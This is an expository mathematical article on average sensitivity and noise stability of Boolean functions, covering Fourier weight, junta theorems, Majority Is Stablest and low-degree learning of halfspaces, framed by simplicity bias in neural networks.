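# Noise stability and average sensitivity as measures of how simple a neural network's function is

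## The two measures and what they perturb

Average sensitivity and noise stability measure how complicated a function is. Average sensitivity is the number of input coordinates that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over inputs. Noise stability is how closely the outputs agree on two inputs that differ by random noise on every coordinate. Both come from the analysis of Boolean functions, a field that also covers voting rules, circuits and learning algorithms. Machine-learning researchers have since adopted them to describe the functions that neural networks learn.

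A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Many different functions can match the same examples. For instance, a function that takes ten bits and outputs "yes" or "no" has 1,024 possible inputs. If 500 distinct training examples fix the output on 500 of them, the other 524 outputs are free, so 2^524 different functions fit the training data perfectly. On any one unseen input, half of these functions output "yes" and half output "no". A network can therefore generalise, meaning be accurate on inputs outside the training data, only if the training procedure favours some of the fitting functions over the rest.

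*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) puts this in Bayesian terms. If the weights are drawn at random, each function has some probability of turning up, called its prior probability. Discarding every draw that disagrees with a training example leaves the relative odds of the remaining functions unchanged, so the prior determines which of them are likely. Actual training uses gradient descent, which makes a long series of small corrections to the weights, but Bhattamishra and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which gradient descent and random sampling favoured much the same functions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) lists the preference that a training algorithm imposes as one of the organising questions of deep learning theory.

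The usual answer is simplicity bias, the tendency of a trained network to settle on a simple function among those that fit its training data. According to *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026), networks often converge to the simplest functions that explain the data. But *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) describes transformers, the type of network behind large language models, that fail to learn from noisy data because of this bias. The claim that networks settle on simple functions means little without an independent definition of "simple". Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function, is a natural candidate, but no algorithm can compute it. Anyone who can run a function on random inputs can estimate its average sensitivity and noise stability.

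### Functions as sums of products of bits

The definitions here follow the standard textbook, *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (O'Donnell, 2014). Each bit is +1 or -1 instead of 1 or 0. A Boolean function f takes n such bits, x₁ to xₙ, and returns +1 or -1; a real-valued Boolean function takes the same inputs and may return any real number. The product of a set of bits, called a parity function, is +1 when an even number of them are -1, and -1 otherwise.

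Every function on n bits, real-valued or not, equals exactly one weighted sum of parities. This sum is its Fourier expansion:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) · ∏_{i in S} xᵢ

Here S runs over all 2^n sets of coordinates, and the empty set contributes a constant. No bit appears squared, because the square of ±1 is 1. The coefficient f̂(S) is the average, over all inputs, of f(x) times the parity of S, which is the product of the bits in S. For a function with outputs ±1, this average is the fraction of inputs on which f agrees with the parity minus the fraction on which it disagrees.

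The formula works because different parities are uncorrelated. When two of them are multiplied, the shared bits cancel, which leaves the parity of a non-empty set, and that parity is +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half. The cross terms in the average of f(x)² therefore vanish, so the average equals the sum of the squared coefficients, which is Parseval's identity. If the outputs are ±1, this sum is 1.

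The Fourier weight at degree k, W^k[f], is the part of that sum contributed by sets of exactly k bits. W^0 is the square of the function's average output. Weight at degree 1 reflects bits that act separately, and weight at high degree reflects interactions among many bits. A function has spectral concentration when nearly all its weight lies at low degrees. O'Donnell calls f ε-concentrated up to degree k if its weight above degree k is at most ε.

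A function can also be simple in the sense that it depends on few of its inputs. A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its coordinates. A dictator, which returns one fixed input bit, is a 1-junta. A k-junta has no weight above degree k, but a real-valued function of low degree need not be a junta. For example, the mean of n bits has all its weight at degree 1 but depends on every bit.

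### Flipping one bit

A coordinate is pivotal at an input if flipping it alone changes the output. The influence of coordinate i, Inf_i[f], is the probability that i is pivotal at a uniformly random input. Influence began as a measure of voting power. As O'Donnell recounts, the geneticist Penrose introduced it in 1946, and the lawyer Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965 and sued the board of Nassau County, New York, whose voting system gave some towns zero influence.

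Average sensitivity, I[f], also called total influence, is the sum of all n influences. It equals the average number of pivotal coordinates at a random input. It is 0 for a constant function, 1 for a dictator and n for the parity of all n bits, where every flip changes the output. For the majority function, which is the sign of the sum of an odd number of bits, it is roughly √(2n/π), or about 8 when n is 101. For the logical OR of many bits, it is close to 0 because the output is almost always the same.

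Half the difference between f(x) and the value of f after flipping bit i connects influence to the Fourier expansion. Products in the expansion that do not contain xᵢ stay the same after the flip, so they cancel. Products that contain xᵢ change sign, so they remain with the same coefficients. For a function with outputs ±1, the half-difference is ±1 where i is pivotal and 0 elsewhere, so its average square is the influence of i. By Parseval's identity, this average is the sum of f̂(S)² over all sets S that contain i. For real-valued functions, O'Donnell defines influence as this average square.

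Now add up the influences. The squared coefficient of a set of k bits enters the total k times, once for each member of the set:

I[f] = Σ_k k · W^k[f]

The factor k has a plain meaning: a product of k bits offers k places at which a single flip reverses it.

### Noise on every bit

Noise stability is defined using a pair of inputs, X and Y. X is uniformly random, and Y is made by keeping each bit of X with probability (1+ρ)/2 and flipping it otherwise, independently of the other bits. ρ is the correlation between each bit of X and the corresponding bit of Y, so the inputs are identical at ρ = 1 and independent at ρ = 0. For ρ between 0 and 1, we can equivalently make Y by keeping each bit with probability ρ and otherwise replacing it with a new random bit. The new bit matches the old one half the time, so the bit is unchanged with probability ρ + (1-ρ)/2 = (1+ρ)/2.

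The noise stability of f is the expected product of the two outputs:

Stab_ρ[f] = E[f(X) f(Y)]

For outputs ±1, the noise stability Stab_ρ[f] is the probability that the outputs agree minus the probability that they differ. O'Donnell illustrates this with an election in which each vote has some chance of being misrecorded; the result stays the same with probability ½ + ½ Stab_ρ[f]. Noise sensitivity, NS_δ[f], is the probability that the output changes when every bit flips independently with probability δ. It equals ½ - ½ Stab_ρ[f] with ρ = 1 - 2δ, so the two measures contain the same information.

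The Fourier formula comes from multiplying the expansions of f(X) and f(Y) and averaging. A term that pairs two different sets contains some bit without its partner, and that bit averages to zero. A term that pairs a set of k bits with itself is a product of k independent factors XᵢYᵢ, each with average ρ. What remains is

Stab_ρ[f] = Σ_k ρ^k · W^k[f]

So noise multiplies a product of k bits, on average, by ρ for each bit, or ρ^k in total. The noise operator T_ρ replaces f(x) with the average of f over inputs that have correlation ρ with x. This likewise multiplies the degree-k part of the expansion by ρ^k, so the high-degree parts shrink the most.

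The two measures weight high degrees very differently. At ρ = 0.9, the factor ρ^k is 0.9 at degree 1, about 0.35 at degree 10 and about 0.005 at degree 50. Moving weight from degree 50 to degree 100 therefore barely changes noise stability, but it doubles that weight's contribution to average sensitivity. A small, rapidly varying component can thus greatly increase average sensitivity while leaving noise stability almost unchanged. For example, the real-valued function √0.99 · x₁ + 0.1 · (the product of 100 other bits) has only 1% of its weight at degree 100, yet its average sensitivity is 0.99 + 1 = 1.99, almost twice that of x₁ alone. Its noise stability at ρ = 0.9 is 0.891, compared with 0.9 for x₁.

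Average sensitivity is the slope of Stab_ρ[f] at ρ = 1, which equals Σ k · W^k[f]. For functions with outputs ±1, NS_δ[f] is therefore close to δ · I[f] when δ is tiny, since two flips in the same input are then rare. For larger δ, δ · I[f] is still an upper bound on NS_δ[f], but often a poor one. Average sensitivity is a single number, while noise stability has one value for each ρ. Flipping an input has an obvious meaning only for bits, but correlated noise also applies directly to Gaussian inputs.

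### Majority on three bits

The majority of three bits is small enough to work by hand. Start with the coefficient of x₁. The majority agrees with x₁ on six of the eight inputs and disagrees on two, so the coefficient is 6/8 - 2/8 = ½, and by symmetry x₂ and x₃ have the same one. The product x₁x₂x₃ agrees with the majority only on the two unanimous inputs, which gives 2/8 - 6/8 = -½. The constant and the products of two bits have coefficient zero, because reversing all three votes reverses the majority but leaves those terms as they were. Hence

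f = ½(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) - ½x₁x₂x₃

The squared coefficients are four quarters and sum to 1, as Parseval's identity requires. Three of the quarters belong to degree 1 and one to degree 3, so W^1 = ¾ and W^3 = ¼. The two formulas then give

I[f] = 1 · ¾ + 3 · ¼ = 3/2

Stab_ρ[f] = ¾ρ + ¼ρ³

Counting flips confirms the average sensitivity. No single flip changes the outcome on the two unanimous inputs. The other six inputs split two to one, and flipping either vote on the winning side changes the outcome. That makes 12 pivotal votes over eight inputs, or 3/2 per input, and each bit has influence ½.

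A direct calculation also confirms the noise stability formula at ρ = ½, where each bit flips with probability ¼. The majority of a unanimous input stays the same unless at least two bits flip, so it stays the same with probability 54/64. For a split input, the probability is 42/64. A quarter of all inputs are unanimous, so the overall probability is 45/64. The noise stability is twice that minus 1, or 13/32, which matches the formula's ⅜ + 1/32.

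| Function of three bits | W^1 | W^3 | I[f] | Stab_ρ[f] | Chance of a changed output when each bit flips with probability ¼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | ρ | 0.250 |
| Majority | ¾ | ¼ | 3/2 | ¾ρ + ¼ρ³ | 0.297 |
| Parity | 0 | 1 | 3 | ρ³ | 0.438 |

### Differences in normalisation

Average sensitivity figures from different papers are often not directly comparable. Bhattamishra and colleagues write input bits as 0 and 1, which doesn't affect the result, but in their experiments they also divide average sensitivity by n to compare inputs of different lengths. The divided figure is the probability that flipping one randomly chosen bit changes the output, so the parity of all n bits scores 1 and three-bit majority scores ½. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, do not divide by n, so parity scores n. They sum the squared differences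 in output and multiply by ¼, which matches O'Donnell's definition and also covers real-valued functions. For example, the mean of n bits scores 1/n.

The coding of the outputs matters more. If three-bit majority returns 0 and 1 instead of ±1, every difference in output halves. The formula with squared differences then gives 3/8 instead of 3/2, although a flip is still just as likely to change the output. Noise stability also changes, from ¾ρ + ¼ρ³ to a quarter of that plus ¼, where the added ¼ appears because the recoded function no longer averages zero. Even with outputs ±1, a function that nearly always returns the same value has high noise stability simply because its W^0 is close to 1.

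Definitions of spectral concentration also differ slightly. Haris and colleagues count the weight at degree k or higher, as a share of the function's total weight, while O'Donnell counts the weight above degree k. The two ways of adding noise are also easy to confuse. Keeping a bit with probability (1+ρ)/2 and otherwise redrawing it at random, instead of flipping it, produces a correlation of (1+ρ)/2, so the noise is milder than ρ suggests.

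## What each measure proves about a Boolean function, 1988 to 2005

Low average sensitivity and high noise stability both imply that a function has most of its Fourier weight at low degrees. For functions with outputs ±1, low average sensitivity also implies that the function is close to a junta, meaning that a few bits nearly determine its output. High noise stability does not imply this, since the majority function is stable but its output depends on every bit.

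### Average sensitivity as the limit of small noise

The slope of Stab_ρ[f] at ρ = 1 is I[f], because each factor ρ^k in its formula has slope k there. Close to ρ = 1, therefore,

Stab_ρ[f] ≈ ‖f‖² - (1-ρ) · I[f]

where ‖f‖² is the average of f(x)², which is 1 for outputs ±1.

The weights W^k are never negative, so Stab_ρ[f] is a convex function of ρ between 0 and 1 and lies on or above its tangent at ρ = 1. If f has outputs ±1, this means Stab_ρ[f] ≥ 1 - (1-ρ) · I[f] for every ρ in that range. Substituting ρ = 1-2δ gives NS_δ[f] ≤ δ · I[f].

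The same bound can be proved without Fourier weights. Suppose we go through the coordinates in order and flip each with probability δ. The final output can differ from the original only if some step changed it. Just before step i, the string is uniformly random, so bit i is pivotal with probability Inf_i[f]. The bit is flipped independently with probability δ, so step i changes the output with probability δ · Inf_i[f]. The probability that the final output differs is at most the sum over all steps, which is δ · I[f].

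This sum also counts changes that later steps undo, so it can be far too large. For the majority of 1,001 bits at δ = 0.1, the true probability is about 0.20, but the sum is about 2.5, which is useless as a bound because no probability exceeds 1. The bound is good when few bits flip. At δ = 1/n, where one bit flips on average, O'Donnell shows that NS_δ[f] lies between 0.43 and 1 times I[f]/n. The average sensitivity divided by n, which Bhattamishra and colleagues report, therefore equals the noise sensitivity at this noise rate up to a factor of about 2.3.

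There is also a lower bound on stability. The weights of a function with outputs ±1 sum to 1, so we can treat them as the probabilities of a random degree k, whose mean is I[f]. Since ρ^k is convex in k, its average is at least its value at the mean degree:

Stab_ρ[f] ≥ ρ^(I[f])

A function with low average sensitivity is therefore stable under moderate noise as well as very small noise. The converse is false, and the majority function, discussed below, is a counterexample.

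### Two bounds on the weight at high degrees

Write W^≥T[f] for the total weight at degree T and above. In the formula for average sensitivity, every unit of this weight has a factor of at least T, so I[f] ≥ T · W^≥T[f] and

W^≥T[f] ≤ I[f] / T

The corresponding bound for noise stability starts from the amount of stability that noise removes, ‖f‖² - Stab_ρ[f] = Σ_k (1-ρ^k) · W^k[f]. At degree T and above the factor 1-ρ^k is at least 1-ρ^T. Hence, for ρ between 0 and 1,

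W^≥T[f] ≤ (‖f‖² - Stab_ρ[f]) / (1-ρ^T)

Both bounds also hold for real-valued functions. If we divide the numerator and denominator of the second bound by 1-ρ and let ρ go to 1, the numerator tends to I[f], by the slope relation, and the denominator tends to T. The stability bound therefore tends to I[f]/T, which is the average sensitivity bound. By choosing ρ, we can make the stability bound at least as good as the average sensitivity bound, or as close to it as we like, but a fixed ρ doesn't guarantee this.

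Which bound is better at a fixed ρ depends on the degrees at which the function has its weight. One unit of weight at degree k adds k/T to the average sensitivity bound and (1-ρ^k)/(1-ρ^T) to the noise stability bound. These contributions are equal at k = 0 and k = T. Between those degrees, the noise stability contribution is larger, because 1-ρ^k rises steeply at first and then flattens. Above T it is smaller, and it never exceeds 1/(1-ρ^T), while k/T grows without limit. With T = 10 and ρ = 0.9, a unit of weight at degree 1 adds 0.10 to the average sensitivity bound and 0.15 to the noise stability bound, while a unit at degree 100 adds 10 and 1.54, respectively. Average sensitivity therefore gives the better bound when the weight lies well below T, and noise stability does when the function has a long tail of weight at high degrees.

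O'Donnell ties the degree T to the noise rate δ by setting T = 1/δ. With ρ = 1-2δ, this makes 1-ρ^T at least 1-e^(-2), or about 0.86. For outputs ±1, the weight at degree 1/δ and above is then at most about 2.3 · NS_δ[f]. Bounds of this kind later became guarantees for learning algorithms.

### Four functions compared

The table gives both measures, and both bounds with T = 10, for functions with outputs ±1. For majority, it uses the large-n limit where the difference from the exact value is too small to matter.

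| Function | I[f] | Stab at ρ = 0.9 | Stab at ρ = 0.5 | True weight at degree 10 and above | Bound I[f]/10 | Stability bound at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator | 1 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Parity of 3 bits | 3 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Majority of 1,001 bits | about 25 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| Parity of 1,001 bits | 1,001 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1 | 100 | 1.5 |

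The total weight is 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. Average sensitivity gives such a bound for majority, while noise stability shows that its high-degree weight is at most 0.44. Average sensitivity gives the tighter bound for the dictator and the parity of three bits, which have no weight beyond degree 3.

Both measures rank the dictator as the simplest and the long parity as the least simple. Among functions that return +1 and -1 equally often, which O'Donnell calls unbiased, the dictator and its negation have the lowest average sensitivity, I[f], and the highest noise stability, Stab_ρ[f]. An unbiased function has W^0 = 0, so every unit of weight adds at least 1 to I[f] and at most ρ to Stab_ρ[f]. A function reaches these bounds only if all its weight is at degree 1, and among functions with outputs ±1, only a dictator or its negation has that property.

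The order of the two functions in the middle depends on the measure and the noise level. The parity of three bits is much simpler than majority by average sensitivity, 3 against about 25. It is also simpler by stability at ρ = 0.9, though narrowly, but at ρ = 0.5 majority is much more stable. Their stability curves cross near ρ = 0.88, where noise flips about 6% of the bits.

The curves cross because the two functions have their Fourier weight at different degrees. All of the parity's weight is at degree 3, so its stability is ρ³, which falls quickly under heavy noise. Majority has about 0.64 of its weight at degree 1, 0.11 at degree 3 and 0.05 at degree 5, followed by a long tail. The degree-1 part survives heavy noise well. The tail accounts for most of the average sensitivity but disappears even under light noise. Any claim that one function is simpler than another by noise stability therefore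 has to specify ρ.

### Why low average sensitivity forces a junta

A k-junta has average sensitivity at most k, however many irrelevant bits its input has. *An unified approach to the Junta theorem for discrete and continuous models* (2017) describes Friedgut's junta theorem as a kind of converse to this fact. An exact version is easier to prove. If f has outputs ±1 and no weight above degree k, it depends on at most k · 2^(k-1) bits.

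The proof uses D_i f(x) from the definition of influence, which is half the difference between the values of f with bit i set to +1 and to -1. It is a polynomial of degree at most k-1, so it is either zero everywhere or non-zero on at least a fraction 2^(1-k) of inputs. For outputs ±1, the fraction of inputs where D_i f is non-zero is the influence of bit i. Every relevant bit therefore has influence at least 2^(1-k). The influences sum to at most k, so at most k · 2^(k-1) bits are relevant.

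In practice, functions seldom have exactly zero weight above some degree. Kahn, Kalai and Linial (1988) supplied the tool for functions that only come close. Their theorem answered Ben-Or and Linial's question about how small the largest influence of any voter can be. The influences of an unbiased function of n votes sum to at least 1, so the largest is at least 1/n. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that if the outputs are ±1, the largest is at least of order (log n)/n. Ben-Or and Linial had already built a nearly unbiased function, "tribes", whose largest influence matches this bound up to a constant factor.

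The proof obtains a result about single flips by adding noise to every bit. Let M be the largest influence of an unbiased f with outputs ±1. In the version that O'Donnell gives, the argument is one chain of inequalities:

3 · 3^(-I[f]) ≤ 3 · Stab_⅓[f] ≤ Σ_i Stab_⅓[D_i f] ≤ Σ_i Inf_i[f]^(3/2) ≤ √M · I[f]

The first inequality is the earlier lower bound ρ^(I[f]) with ρ = ⅓. The second holds because a product of k bits appears in k of the half-differences, each time with one bit fewer. It therefore contributes k · (⅓)^(k-1) times its Fourier weight, which is at least 3 · (⅓)^k times that weight. The last follows from replacing one factor √Inf_i[f] in each term by √M.

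The third inequality is the substantive step. D_i f takes only the values -1, 0 and 1, and is non-zero on a fraction Inf_i[f] of the inputs. When that fraction is small, noise moves most of these inputs to points where D_i f is zero, because small subsets of the Boolean cube have large boundaries. The average square of D_i f is Inf_i[f] without noise, but the corresponding quantity with noise at ρ = ⅓ is at most Inf_i[f]^(3/2), which is much smaller when Inf_i[f] is small.

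Rearranging the chain gives M ≥ 9 · 9^(-I[f]) / I[f]². An unbiased function with average sensitivity 2 therefore has a bit with influence at least 0.028, regardless of its number of inputs. The (log n)/n theorem follows from two cases. If I[f] is at least of order log n, the average influence, I[f]/n, is at least of order (log n)/n. If I[f] is smaller, the inequality gives an M much larger than (log n)/n.

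Friedgut (1998) extended the conclusion from one influential bit to the whole function. Friedgut's junta theorem states that every f with outputs ±1 differs on at most a fraction ε of inputs from some function that depends on at most exp(O(I[f]/ε)) bits. For fixed I[f] and ε, this bound does not grow with n.

In the proof, J is the set of bits whose influence exceeds a small threshold τ. Since the influences sum to I[f], J has at most I[f]/τ members. Every other bit has a small influence, so the noise argument shows that products of at most I[f]/ε bits carry little weight if they include a bit outside J. Longer products carry at most ε in total, by the tail bound I[f]/T. The remaining terms form a polynomial in the bits of J with nearly all the weight of f, so a function of those bits alone approximates f. *On the structure of subsets of the discrete cube with small edge* (2016) notes that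 Falik and Samorodnitsky later found more combinatorial proofs of both theorems, using martingales instead of Fourier analysis.

With the constants in O'Donnell's proof, the theorem allows a junta of about 10²² bits when average sensitivity is 2 and ε = 0.1. Better constants would reduce this number, but the exponential dependence on I[f] is unavoidable. The theorem is informative when n grows while I[f] stays fixed, but it is of little use for a particular function with a few hundred inputs.

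The condition that outputs are ±1 is also essential. O'Donnell shows that the theorem of Kahn, Kalai and Linial fails for bounded real outputs, using the sum of n bits divided by √n, with any value outside the range from -1 to 1 replaced by the nearer end of the range. Flipping one bit changes the output by at most 2/√n, so each influence is at most 1/n and the average sensitivity is at most 1, but the variance doesn't shrink as n grows. The function is also not a junta, because by symmetry any m of the bits account for at most a share m/n of its variance. The proof fails at the third inequality because a small influence no longer means that D_i f is rarely non-zero, as it does for ±1 outputs. Here D_i f is often non-zero but always tiny.

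### Majority is stable and depends on every bit

By the central limit theorem, the sum of the bits of X and the sum of the bits of Y, each divided by √n, behave for large n like two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ. We can picture such a pair by drawing one random point in the plane from a distribution with no preferred direction, then projecting it onto two lines through the origin at an angle θ, where cos θ = ρ. The projections have opposite signs with probability θ/π. For large n the noise stability of majority is therefore

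1 - 2θ/π = (2/π) · arcsin ρ

The formula does not contain n, so if each vote flips with probability 1%, the result of a large election changes with probability about 6.4%, whether there are a thousand voters or a billion. Average sensitivity, by contrast, grows like √n. With 1,001 voters, about 5% of inputs split 501 to 500, and on these inputs each of the 501 votes for the winner is pivotal. No vote is pivotal on any other input, so the average sensitivity is about 5% of 501, or about 25.

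Majority is also far from any small junta. The best guess of the result from m of the n votes is the majority of those m votes. The sum of the m votes has correlation √(m/n) with the sum of all votes, so the same angle argument gives the error rate. A guess from 100 of 1,001 votes is wrong about 40% of the time. To be wrong at most 10% of the time, a function has to depend on about 90% of the votes. Majority meets any stability requirement below its limit of (2/π) · arcsin ρ, even though every bit has the same small influence.

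Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm (1999) were the first to study noise stability of Boolean functions explicitly, according to O'Donnell. One of their main examples came from percolation, a model in which each link of a grid is open or closed at random and the function records whether an open path crosses the grid. *Interactions of Computational Complexity Theory and Mathematics* (2017) cites their result that percolation is extremely sensitive to noise. *Noise stability of functions with low influences* (Mossel, O'Donnell and Oleszkiewicz, 2008) reports that they also showed that every function that stays stable as n grows is correlated with some weighted majority, the sign of a weighted sum of bits. The weights may be equal, as in majority, or concentrated on one bit, as in a dictator. Correlation is a weak conclusion, since the function can still differ from that weighted majority on many inputs.

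Mossel and colleagues, whose paper first circulated in 2005, settled how stable a function can be when no bit matters much. Their theorem, "Majority Is Stablest", fixes ρ below 1 and a margin ε. It then provides a threshold τ, independent of n, such that every f with mean zero, outputs between -1 and 1, and all influences at most τ satisfies

Stab_ρ[f] ≤ (2/π) · arcsin ρ + ε

The question had two sources. Kalai had asked which voting rules are least likely to produce a cycle when voters rank three candidates, and Khot and others needed the bound to show that certain optimisation problems are hard to approximate.

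The proof replaces the random bits with Gaussian variables. If every influence is small, this barely changes the distribution of a low-degree polynomial. Mossel and colleagues call this result an invariance principle. High-degree functions must first be smoothed slightly, which hardly affects their stability. Borell had already shown in 1985 that half-spaces, the continuous counterpart of majorities, are the most stable sets in the Gaussian setting. *Majority is Stablest* (2012) later gave a proof that works entirely on the Boolean cube, and *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability* (2012) showed that low-influence functions can approach the limit only if they are close to weighted majorities.

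The theorem also implies that an unbiased function clearly more stable than majority must have an influential bit. At ρ = 0.9 the threshold is about 0.713. A function above the threshold need not be close to a small junta. For example, a function that returns x₁ when x₁ and x₂ agree, and otherwise returns the majority of many other bits, has stability of about 0.77 at ρ = 0.9. Both x₁ and x₂ have influence ½, but on half of all inputs the result still depends on all the other bits. In lectures in 2012, O'Donnell described the general pattern that every Boolean function has a "junta part" and a "Gaussian part". Either part can be large in a stable function.

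### Tails thin enough to force a junta

Majority is concentrated at low degrees but is not a junta, so spectral concentration alone does not make a function a junta. The weight must fall off faster than majority's, which is about 0.51/√d above degree d when n is much larger than d. Bourgain (2001) proved that this rate is nearly the dividing line. In the form that Mossel and colleagues quote, an unbiased function with outputs ±1 and all influences at most 10^(-d) has weight of at least d^(-1/2-o(1)) above degree d, where o(1) tends to zero as d grows. An unbiased function with less weight above degree d must therefore have a bit with influence above 10^(-d). Majority shows that the exponent ½ cannot be lowered.

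Kindler and Safra (2002) showed that, for a fixed degree k, a function with outputs ±1 and a sufficiently small weight ε above degree k is close to another ±1 function with no weight above degree k. By the exact theorem above, that second function depends on at most k · 2^(k-1) bits. The case k = 1 goes back to Friedgut, Kalai and Naor. In that case, an unbiased function with all but a small amount δ of its weight at degree 1 differs from a dictator or its negation on only about a fraction δ/4 of inputs.

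Juntas and majority differ in how fast their stability falls from 1 as noise increases. Let η = 1-ρ be small. A k-junta loses at most kη of its stability, because its average sensitivity is at most k. Majority loses more, about 0.9 · √η. At η = 0.01, a 3-junta loses at most 0.03, while majority loses about 0.09. "Majority Is Stablest" implies that any unbiased function with sufficiently small influences must lose nearly 0.9 · √η or more. A single high value of Stab_ρ[f] cannot show whether f is more like a junta or more like majority, but values at several ρ close to 1 can give evidence.

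Knowing both measures can shrink the junta in Friedgut's theorem. Friedgut uses average sensitivity to count the influential bits and again to bound the high-degree weight, and the second use causes the exponential dependence on I[f]. If a noise stability bound limits the weight above degree k to at most ε, O'Donnell obtains a junta on at most (I[f]³/ε²) · 9^k bits. For weighted majorities, which are noise-stable whatever their weights, k depends only on ε, and a refinement reduces the junta for fixed ε to roughly I[f]² bits, up to logarithmic factors. This is nearly the best possible, because majority has an I[f]² of about 0.64n and no junta on a vanishing share of the n bits approximates it closely.

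## How stability became a guarantee of learnability, 1993 to 2008

A function with little weight above degree k is easy to learn from random examples if k is small. Linial, Mansour and Nisan proved this in a paper first published in 1989, with a journal version in 1993. Their result converts any upper bound on high-degree weight, including the bounds from average sensitivity and noise stability, into a bound on the running time of a specific learning algorithm.

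The setting is a version of the "probably approximately correct" model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner sees random inputs and their labels f(x), and knows in advance only that f belongs to some class of functions. With high probability, it must produce a hypothesis that disagrees with f on at most a small fraction of inputs. Valiant's learner must succeed for any distribution of the inputs, whereas Linial, Mansour and Nisan treated the case where the inputs are uniformly random. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) recounts early signs that learning is easier in this case.

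### The low-degree algorithm

Each coefficient f̂(S) is an average over all inputs, so a learner can estimate it from a random sample. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Draw m random examples. For every set S of at most k coordinates, average the label times the parity of S over the examples.
2. Multiply each estimate by its parity and add up the results, which gives a polynomial p of degree at most k.
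3. On a new input x, output the sign of p(x).

Wherever the sign of p(x) is wrong, p(x) and f(x) differ by at least 1, because f(x) is +1 or -1. The probability of a wrong answer is therefore at most the average of (f(x) - p(x))². By Parseval's identity, this average is the sum of the squared differences between the coefficients of f and p. Up to degree k, these differences are estimation errors. Above degree k, p has no coefficients at all, so the differences are the coefficients of f itself. Hence

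Pr[wrong answer] ≤ (total squared estimation error) + (weight of f above degree k)

More examples reduce the first term but do nothing to the second, which only a higher k can reduce.

The number of examples needed depends on N, the number of sets with at most k members, which is of order n^k for fixed k. Averaging over m examples estimates one coefficient with an expected squared error of at most 1/m, and O'Donnell points out that the same examples can be used for all N coefficients. The total expected squared error is then at most N/m, so about N/ε examples keep the first term near ε. With 100 input bits and k = 3, there are 166,751 coefficients, and about 3.3 million examples reduce the expected estimation error to 0.05. With k = 10, there are about 19 trillion coefficients.

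The resulting hypothesis, also described in O'Donnell's textbook, is a weighted vote over all the training examples, in which an example's weight depends only on how many of its bits differ from the new input. The algorithm never searches the class for a function that fits, and its hypothesis need not belong to the class.

Linial, Mansour and Nisan applied the algorithm to circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates polynomial in n. They showed that such circuits have nearly all their weight at degrees up to a power of log n, so the algorithm runs in time n raised to a power of log(n/ε), which is more than polynomial but far less than exponential. Their proof analyzed how a circuit changes when most of its inputs are fixed at random, a technique specific to circuits.

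### From noise sensitivity to a cutoff degree

The algorithm is the same for every class, so it remains only to find a suitable k. Bshouty and Tamon (1996) used average sensitivity to do this for monotone functions, whose output never falls from +1 to -1 when an input bit rises from -1 to +1. The influence of each bit of a monotone function equals its degree-1 coefficient. The squares of these n coefficients sum to at most 1, so their sum, the average sensitivity I[f], is at most √n. The tail bound I[f]/T then gives a cutoff degree k of √n/ε and a running time of n^(O(√n/ε)).

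In 2002, Klivans, O'Donnell and Servedio used noise sensitivity instead, in *Learning Intersections and Thresholds of Halfspaces*. The weight of f above degree 1/δ is less than 2.32 · NS_δ[f]. If we have an upper bound on NS_δ[f] that holds for every function in a class, we can therefore choose δ so that 2.32 times this bound equals ε, and set k = 1/δ.

Their main application was to halfspaces. A halfspace is the sign of a weighted sum of the bits minus a threshold, so majority is the halfspace with equal weights and threshold zero. In *Noise Sensitivity of Boolean Functions and Applications to Percolation*, Benjamini, Kalai and Schramm had shown that the noise sensitivity of a halfspace is of order at most δ^(1/4). They asked for the best exponent. Peres, in *Noise Stability of Weighted Majority*, proved that it is ½:

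NS_δ[f] ≤ 2√δ for every halfspace f

The bound does not depend on the weights, the threshold or the number of bits.

The core of the proof is short if the threshold is zero, δ = 1/m for a whole number m, and no sum is exactly zero. The proof puts each coordinate at random into one of m bins. A given bin receives each coordinate independently with probability δ, so flipping every bit in that bin is the same as adding noise. The flip reverses the sign of the weighted sum only if the bin's share is larger in absolute value than the rest of the sum, and then the share has the same sign as the total. Otherwise the other bins determine the sign of the total, and the bin's share has that sign half the time. The share of a given bin therefore has the same sign as the total with probability ½ + ½ NS_δ[f].

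On average, then, the number of bins that agree with the total exceeds m/2 by (m/2) · NS_δ[f]. But the signs of the m shares are independent fair coin tosses, and in m tosses the number of times the more common outcome occurs exceeds m/2 by at most √m/2 on average. So NS_δ[f] ≤ 1/√m = √δ. The constant 2 in the theorem allows for ties and for other values of δ. The exponent 1/2 cannot be improved, because the noise sensitivity of majority is about (2/π)√δ when n is large.

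Peres found this proof in 1999 and described it to O'Donnell, who worked with Klivans and Servedio on its consequences for learning. Setting 2.32 · 2√δ equal to ε gives a cutoff degree of about 22/ε². Klivans and colleagues derived their own bound, which gives a cutoff degree of (21/ε)². Their bound is sharper for halfspaces that nearly always return the same value but has a larger constant in general. Either way, the degree is of order 1/ε² and the running time is n^(O(1/ε²)), which is polynomial in n for any fixed ε.

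The exponent is very large in practice. Suppose we want an error of at most 10%, split equally between estimation and the weight above degree k. With Peres's constant, ε = 0.05 gives a cutoff degree of about 8,600. A function of n < 8,600 bits has no terms above that degree, so the algorithm would estimate all 2^n coefficients. Zhao also notes that running times of this form can be too slow to explain why neural networks learn efficiently.

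Linear programming could already learn a single halfspace in polynomial time under any distribution of inputs, so the result was useful mainly for functions of several halfspaces. If f combines the outputs of k halfspaces in any way, noise can change f only by changing at least one of those outputs, so NS_δ[f] is at most of order k√δ. The cutoff degree is then of order k²/ε². This gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for learning even the intersection of two arbitrary halfspaces, which accepts an input only if both halfspaces do, from uniformly random examples.

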